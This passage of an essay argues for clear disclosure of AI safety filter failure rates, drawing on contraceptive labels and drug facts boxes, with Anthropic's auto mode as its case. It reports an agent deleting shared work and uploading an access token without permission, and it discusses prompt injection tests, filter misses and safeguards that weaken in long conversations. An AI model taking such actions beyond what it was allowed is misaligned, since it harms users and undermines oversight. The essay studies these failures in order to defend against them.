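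Auto mode similarly returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, possibly when the agent has been working alone for hours. The user then has to judge a command without having followed the work that led to it. If the user approves the command and it destroys something, the logs will contain a record of human approval.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that many approaches to AI safety end up "laundering responsibility" by passing it to front-line developers and consumers. They think safety depends on a whole system of people, organizations and incentives, and that companies put too much effort into improving individual parts, such as filters. They cite the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which happened after Boeing added an automated system without telling pilots about key differences from an earlier version. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical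 Terms*, Dobbe (2025) argues that people should not call harm from foreseeable malfunctions "unintended".

The accusation is too broad when it includes the filters themselves, because a filter that stops most dangerous actions reduces harm, whoever is blamed for the rest. The accusation fits better when a company tells users to catch what the filter misses, even though its own tests show that people rarely do.

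The opposing worry is that if users could never take on any responsibility, companies would have good reason to stop offering them choices. A developer who understands that an agent may wreck a disposable test project should be able to let it work on the project overnight. Scanlon points out that people value making their own decisions partly because losing that right suggests they are incompetent, and that they don't want the trouble of constantly supervising one another. In a later lecture, *Health Care and Responsibility* (2019), he distinguishes having the authority to make a decision from limiting what other people owe you. A company can therefore leave a decision to the user and still owe the user a reasonably safe product.

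Elish's objection is about people who lack control, so users can still be responsible for what they do control, such as which folder the agent works in, which passwords it can reach and whether a backup exists. But a developer can't control how the filter interprets a phrase like "clean up". If the filter treats that phrase as permission to erase a colleague's work on a shared server, most of the blame belongs with Anthropic, unless the developer had a specific reason to expect that mistake.

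## How to state a failure rate so that people can use it

To decide sensibly which folder an agent works in and whether to keep a backup, users need some idea of how often the agent does damage. Contraceptive labels, now including one for a phone app, are a good model because they give failure rates for ordinary, imperfect use.

### Failures per 100 women

Contraceptive failure rates usually count how many of 100 women get pregnant in their first year of using a method. The Guttmacher Institute, a research organization, distinguishes the typical-use rate, which covers everyone who uses the method, from the perfect-use rate, which covers only people who use it consistently and correctly.

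In *Three-Year Contraceptive Failure Rates During the HER Salt Lake Contraceptive Initiative*, Sanders, Carter and colleagues (2026) compared older published rates of both kinds with those from their own study of 4,275 people in Utah. The table adds the FDA's (2018) figures for Natural Cycles, an app that predicts fertile days from a woman's temperature and menstrual cycle.

| Pregnancies per 100 users in the first year | Perfect use | Typical use | Utah study |
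|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 0.3 | 7 | 1.9 |
| Male condom | 2 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Implant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Natural Cycles app | 1.8 | 6.5 | – |

Stating how many people experience a failure in a year gives readers a number they can apply to themselves. For a couple who has sex 100 times a year, an average risk of 0.14 percent each time adds up to the 13 percent in the table, even though 0.14 percent sounds negligible. Auto mode's 17 percent miss rate, by contrast, sounds alarming, but it is a share of dangerous actions, not of users.

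Failure rates for birth control methods are easy to compare when they all use the same group size. The FDA's (2024) public chart lists only the rates for actual use, which is sensible because few readers can count on using a method perfectly.

The difference between the two rates indicates how much depends on the user. The pill's rate rises from 0.3 to 7 because people forget pills or run out of them, while the implant's hardly changes because users have nothing to remember. But users may not be to blame for the whole difference. In the Utah study, participants could start their chosen method the same day, received three months of pills at once and got free refills, and only 1.9 per 100 pill users became pregnant in the first year.

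This is an imperfect test of free refills because the participants knew they were in a study, some of those who dropped out may have become pregnant, and the usual rate of 7 comes from a national survey with different methods. But the results suggest that some "user error" comes from the conditions in which people use a product. The same is probably true when a developer approves a dangerous command after 50 harmless prompts. So an AI company that published separate rates for careful and typical use would give useful information, but the gap between them wouldn't measure how much of the harm was the users' fault.

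The condom result in the Utah study shows why readers need to know the uncertainty. It is based on one pregnancy among 52 people, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 11.6 per 100. The app's rate is far more precise. The FDA's figures cover 15,570 women who used it for an average of eight months, so a rate of 6.5 per 100 implies roughly 675 pregnancies and an interval of about 6 to 7.

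### What "93 percent effective" means

In its instructions for users, Natural Cycles (2018) described the app as 93 percent effective under typical use, and explained in the same sentence that 7 women out of 100 get pregnant during a year. Without that explanation, "93 percent effective" could mean either that 93 of 100 users avoid pregnancy or that the app prevents 93 percent of the pregnancies that would otherwise happen.

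For contraception, the two meanings give nearly the same number. According to Pfizer's *Triphasil®-28 Tablets*, a contraceptive pill label, about 85 of 100 women get pregnant in a year without contraception. Reducing that number to 7 prevents about 92 percent of pregnancies.

For a safety filter, the two meanings can give very different percentages. Suppose that without a filter, 20 of 1,000 developers would each suffer one serious loss in a year, and that the filter misses 17 percent of the actions that cause such losses. About 3 of the 1,000 would then suffer a loss. The company could truthfully call the filter "83 percent effective" or "99.7 percent effective". If it stated the risk both with and without the filter, readers wouldn't have to guess which meaning it intended.

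The definition of a failure also affects the rate. In the 2018 instructions, Natural Cycles gave a perfect-use failure rate of 1 in 100, while the FDA gave 1.8 in 100. The FDA's figure includes pregnancies caused by the failure of a condom or other method on a day when the app advised protection. The company's figure may have left these out. Natural Cycles now counts them and puts perfect-use effectiveness at 98 percent.

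When the FDA allowed the app onto the market, it also created a rule for later apps of the same kind. The rule, which appears in FindLaw's *Software application for contraception*, requires the maker to test the app's effectiveness among its intended users. The label must give the results, compare them with other contraceptives and name any factors that may affect accuracy. The maker must also show that, after reading only the directions, people can tell whether the app is meant for them and can use it correctly. AI companies would do well to copy this last requirement, since an accurate notice is of little use to readers who can't act on it.

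### Experiments on tables, percentages and words

Some of the best evidence on how to present such figures comes from research on prescription drugs. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, researchers at Dartmouth, developed the drug facts box, a one-page table that compares the outcomes of people who took a drug with those of people who didn't. In 2009 they and a colleague published two randomized trials of it.

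In both trials, one group saw advertisements for two drugs with facts boxes, and the other saw the advertisements with the standard summary of risks. The drugs had invented names but real data. One trial had 231 participants and concerned heartburn. The other had 219 and concerned heart disease. The results come from Wiencke's *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* and from Schwartz and Woloshin (2013), in *The Drug Facts Box*:

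| | Facts box | Standard summary |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that one heartburn drug was much more effective | 70% | 8% |
| Chose the better heartburn drug | 68% | 31% |
| Knew how much a statin reduced the risk of heart attack | 72% | 9% |

In the heart disease trial, 65 percent of people who saw the standard summary overestimated the statin's benefit by a factor of ten or more.

These effects are large, but the standard summaries gave no data on how well the drugs worked, so the trials are better evidence for publishing numbers than for any particular layout. Participants also answered by mail, according to the health website The Doctor Will See You Now, so they could take their time. Someone switching on an AI feature mid-task is probably less patient.

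Reviewers disagree about how strong the wider evidence is. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, which Woloshin co-wrote, concludes that most consumers can understand the boxes and make better decisions with them. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* notes that a guideline on health information made no clear recommendation because it could include only two small trials of fact boxes. Both trials had positive results.

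The comparison with people who didn't take the drug also helps readers see which problems the drug causes. In a randomized survey, *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects*, people understood side effects better when leaflets included versions of the facts box than when they read standard ones. Schwartz and Woloshin give the example of Abilify, an antipsychotic that doctors also prescribe for depression. In its trials, 25 percent of patients who took it developed akathisia, a severe restlessness, compared with 4 percent of those on a placebo. So the drug caused most of the cases among patients who took it, but probably not all.

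A relative reduction can mislead if the starting rate is missing. One advertisement claimed that Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, cut the risk of stroke by nearly half. The risk fell from 2.8 to 1.5 percent over four years, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. An AI company that says its new model fails half as often as the previous one, without giving either rate, leaves out the same information.

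Researchers have long argued about whether to use percentages or counts. In 1995 the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave students problems such as working out how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have cancer. The students reasoned correctly about 16 percent of the time with percentages and about 46 percent of the time with natural frequencies, which are counts from one group of people. A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found lower success rates, about 4 percent with percentages and 24 percent with natural frequencies, but the advantage of natural frequencies was still clear.

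In a later trial with 2,944 people, Schwartz and Woloshin found that percentages alone worked as well as percentages with frequencies, and sometimes better. This is compatible with Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's result because the tasks were different. Readers of a facts box only had to find a number in a table, while people solving the mammogram problem had to combine a base rate with two error rates.

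Percentages are fine for saying how many users suffer a loss in a year, but counts are better for explaining how many blocked conversations were harmful. For the invented chatbot filter at its high threshold, a company could write that the filter blocks 90 harmful conversations a day and 999 harmless ones. Most readers can see from this, without using the formula, that the great majority of blocks are mistakes.

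Words such as "common" are a poor substitute for either format. European drug leaflets use "common" for side effects that occur in 1 to 10 percent of patients. In 2004 Peter Knapp and colleagues told 120 patients taking statins about side effects, using either words or numbers. Constipation affects about 2.5 percent of patients, but participants who read that it was "common" estimated the chance at 34 percent on average, and those who saw the number estimated it at 8 percent.

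The same word can also hide a large risk. An Abilify advertisement listed akathisia as a "common" side effect, along with headache and nausea, although it affected a quarter of patients in the trials. If a company described its filter's misses as "rare", users would have to guess the rate, and their guesses would probably vary widely.

### Telling people how accurate an AI system is

Experiments on AI systems have mostly looked at the stated accuracy of advice, which isn't quite the same as a filter's miss rate. In experiments published in 2019, Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach asked people to predict the outcomes of speed dates with help from a machine-learning model, and told different groups different accuracy figures for it. People trusted the model more when its stated accuracy was higher, but the performance they saw also affected their trust and could change how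 much weight they gave the stated figure.

This is a problem for safety filters, because most users see no failures for a long time. If the base rate is 1 in 10,000, a developer using auto mode has about a 92 percent chance of seeing no miss in 5,000 checked actions. A filter that missed half as often would be about as likely to produce an uneventful few months, so such a period is weak evidence that the filter is nearly perfect, even though it would feel like good evidence.

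Later work also suggests that stating a system's accuracy mostly raises or lowers people's trust in it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which information about a system's accuracy could increase reliance, and others in which expressing uncertainty reduced it. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) cites a finding that people can come to mistrust a system when they underestimate its accuracy.

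More reliance on an AI system is good for some users and bad for others. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports an experiment in which people answered questions with an AI assistant. They failed to use good advice at a rate of about 41 percent (under-reliance) and accepted bad advice at a rate of about 35 percent (over-reliance). A stated failure rate that raised everyone's trust would reduce the first error and increase the second.

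To reduce both errors, people need to know when the system is likely to fail. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that only some kinds of information about uncertainty help people rely on language models appropriately. For auto mode, the most useful information may be that, in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter interpreted something the user had said too broadly. A developer who knows this can ask the agent to "delete these three local branches" rather than to "clean up old branches", a precaution that the 17 percent figure alone wouldn't suggest.

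### What to include

The experiments and the contraceptive labels suggest that a full disclosure should cover eleven things. The table compares what the public can find out about the contraceptive app with what Anthropic published about auto mode in March and August 2026.

| | Contraceptive app | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Harm counted | Unintended pregnancy | Dangerous actions, whatever damage they would do |
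| Rate per person in ordinary use | 6.5 per 100 women a year | Not published |
| Test or real-use data | Studies of women using the app | Real staff sessions, synthetic cases and planted commands |
| Uncertainty | Number of women studied | Sample sizes |
| Who faces the most risk | Women who recently used hormonal contraception | Work on high-stakes infrastructure |
| Change over long use | Rate for one year | No rates by session length |
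| Comparison | Other contraceptives | Manual approval and no checks |
| What the user can do | Abstain or use protection on days marked red | Review high-stakes changes by hand |
| What the company answers for | The FDA's rule doesn't require this | Not stated with the figures |
| Version and date | 2018 | March figures: a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Who checked | The FDA | Outside firms for some attack tests, Anthropic for the 17 percent |

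Harm is harder to define for an AI safety filter than for contraception, where the outcome being counted is a pregnancy. The actions a filter misses vary widely in severity. Reporting separate rates for minor and serious losses would fix much of this, but nobody can list every way a general-purpose agent might fail. A company should therefore state which harms it counted and avoid implying that they are the only ones.

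An average can also hide a group with a much higher risk. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 users are harmed in a year, an average of 1 in 1,000, and that 50 of those harmed belong to a group of 1,000 users in crisis. The risk is 1 in 20 in that group and about 1 in 2,000 for everyone else. The average would mislead both groups, but believing it would be much worse for the people in crisis.

A company should give a separate failure rate for long use if it has reason to think that its safeguards weaken. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, for example, so a parent would want to know the failure rate in conversations of 200 messages as well as in short ones. For products that people use for years, the company should also state the period the rate covers. In the Utah study, pill users who stayed on the pill had a failure rate of 1.9 per 100 after one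 year and 3.0 after three.

The company should also state what it remains responsible for, because a notice full of instructions can look like a waiver. Where the law already holds a company responsible for failures it could reasonably have prevented, saying so adds little legal risk and corrects a likely misunderstanding, though lawyers may still advise against it.

### Two sample notices for auto mode

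A notice for an individual developer might look like this. Anthropic has not published or endorsed the wording, and the brackets mark information that isn't public.

> Claude sometimes does more than you asked. In past incidents it deleted shared work and uploaded an access token without permission. Auto mode stops most dangerous actions, but some get through. Out of 100 people who use auto mode for a year, about [not published] suffer a serious loss that it failed to prevent. In two tests, auto mode missed 11 and 17 of every 100 dangerous actions. In the first test, people approving commands by hand missed 86 of every 100, but they were paid testers, so you may do better with your own files. We recommend backing up anything you can't replace, keeping passwords and live customer data where Claude can't reach them, saying exactly what Claude may delete or overwrite, and approving commands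 yourself if a mistake could affect a live system. You are responsible for what you let Claude reach, and we remain responsible for failures we could reasonably have prevented. Anthropic ran or paid for both tests and published the results in March and August 2026. We will update this notice by [date].

The first blank is the most important line in the notice, and Anthropic's August figures can't fill it because they cover only flagged sessions. If the company's safety pipeline flags one session in 100, a developer with 500 sessions a year has roughly an 11 percent chance of a serious incident. If it flags one in 10,000, the chance is about 0.12 percent. Most people would take very different precautions in these two cases.

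Without that line, some readers will take "17 of every 100" to mean that 17 percent of users lose data. Leaving out the test results would avoid this mistake, but the notice would then have no numbers. Putting them after the blank at least shows that they measure something different.

A business buyer can use more detail and has more settings to choose. Its version could be a table, with approximate 95 percent intervals in parentheses:

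| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the filter checks | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, new subagents and file changes outside the project. It doesn't check ordinary file edits inside the project. |
| Dangerous actions missed | 17% of 52 real ones (9–30%), 11% of 1,053 planted ones (9–13%), 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic leaks (4.4–7.3%) |
| Prompt injection | 0 successes in 720 attempts (up to 0.4%, or 4% if only the 72 scenarios count as independent) |
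| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 (0.3–0.5%) |
| Share of checked actions that are dangerous | [not published] |
| Serious losses per 1,000 users a year | [needs the line above and data on severity] |
| Miss rate in long sessions | [not published] |
| Current filter's result on the 52 real actions | [not in the August announcement] |
| Effect of the buyer's settings | Trusting more domains or adding exceptions may raise the miss rate: [amount not published] |
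| Outside checks | Trajectory Labs (prompt injection), Apollo Research (synthetic attacks) |
| Who pays for a missed action | [contract clause] |

The first row, which is easy to overlook, covers file edits within the project. Auto mode doesn't run these edits through the filter, because developers can usually review and undo them with version control. An employee who keeps the only copy of a spreadsheet in the project folder may not have that protection, and none of the miss rates includes this risk.

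A large buyer could estimate its own base rate. Suppose its agents take 2 million checked actions a year, and trained reviewers find three dangerous ones in a random sample of 10,000. At that rate, there would be about 600 dangerous actions a year, and the filter would miss about 100 of them. Because the sample contains only three cases, the number of misses could plausibly be from about 20 to 300, even if the 17 percent miss rate is exactly right. This is still much better than no estimate, and the sample would include dangerous actions that nobody noticed at the time.

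The company should test both notices before using them. It could show the new notice to a random half of users and the old one to the rest, then ask both groups what the figures mean. It should also check how many in each group make a backup or restrict the agent's access, since stated intentions are a poor guide to behavior.

### Could precise figures help attackers?

Some details about a filter's failures could help attackers. If a company reported that its filter catches 99 percent of attacks in English and 60 percent in another language, attackers would know which language to use. A list of the prompts that got through would be even more useful to them.

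Many failures involve no attacker. The 17 percent rate for auto mode, for example, concerns overeager actions, so publishing it gives attackers very little. An overall rate for deliberate attacks doesn't help them much either, because it doesn't reveal which attacks work. Attackers can often find weaknesses by trying repeatedly, which an ordinary user can't safely do.

Deciding what to disclose is harder when the fact users need would also help someone get around the filter. OpenAI's statement that safeguards can weaken in long conversations is a useful warning for families, but a determined user could also learn from it that persistence may work. Publishing it still seems right, because that user could easily discover the weakness by continuing to chat, and a family probably wouldn't. The company doesn't have to publish the wording that defeated the filter.

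The usual solution is to give different audiences different amounts of detail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, calls for "transparent and tiered disclosure" along with independent evaluation. It mainly concerns catastrophic misuse, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons, where the case for secrecy is much stronger than for failures such as a deleted folder.

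For a coding agent, the public could get the overall failure rates and the conditions that make failure more likely. Business buyers could get rates for each configuration, and auditors and regulators could see the failed cases. A company might also delay publishing a weakness for a few weeks to fix it. The delay should have a fixed limit, because users are exposed in the meantime and don't know to take precautions.

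### Old numbers and gamed numbers

Published rates can stay in use long after better data exist. Pfizer revised its Triphasil label in April 2022, but the label's table of failure rates comes from a textbook published in 1998. In that table, the typical-use rate for oral contraceptives is 5 percent. Elsewhere on the label, Pfizer puts typical failure rates at less than 3 percent. The rate in the current FDA chart is 7 percent.

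Failure rates for AI go out of date quickly because companies replace models and filters within months. A company should therefore publish each rate with the version tested and the test date, and stop presenting it as current once the model or filter changes substantially. Until there is a new result, the company could say that nobody has measured the current version. Rerunning saved test cases takes little work, so it needn't delay an update for long. But saved cases reflect the mistakes of older models, and a new model may make different ones, so the company also has to keep collecting new cases.

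Companies might also improve the published number without making the product safer, as cigarette makers did with tar ratings. A developer could tune its filter to a known test, classify fewer actions as dangerous, or lower the blocking threshold. A lower threshold reduces misses but blocks more harmless actions, so the false-positive rate should always appear next to the miss rate.

Outside auditors can make the failure rate harder to game by keeping some test cases secret and deciding which actions count as dangerous. The pollution audits in Gujarat suggest that the company shouldn't choose or pay the auditors itself. Even a good audit is only a test, so the company also needs to monitor what happens in real use.

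User reports alone would miss some failures. In the Utah study, Sanders and colleagues found 90 contraceptive failures through surveys and another six by checking health and birth records, even though participants had agreed to regular surveys and pregnancy is hard to overlook. An AI agent's failure can be easier to miss, since a developer may never notice that the agent uploaded a file to the wrong place. An AI company could have reviewers examine a random sample of sessions, with privacy protections, and compare their findings with user reports.

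Many small companies that build on someone else's model couldn't afford all this. The maker of a diet app, for example, can't collect thousands of real failures or hire an auditor every few months. The model's developer could supply tested rates for common configurations, and the app's maker could state which one it uses and what it has changed. If the app's maker has removed a safeguard or added an untested one, it should disclose that in the notice and leave the rate blank.
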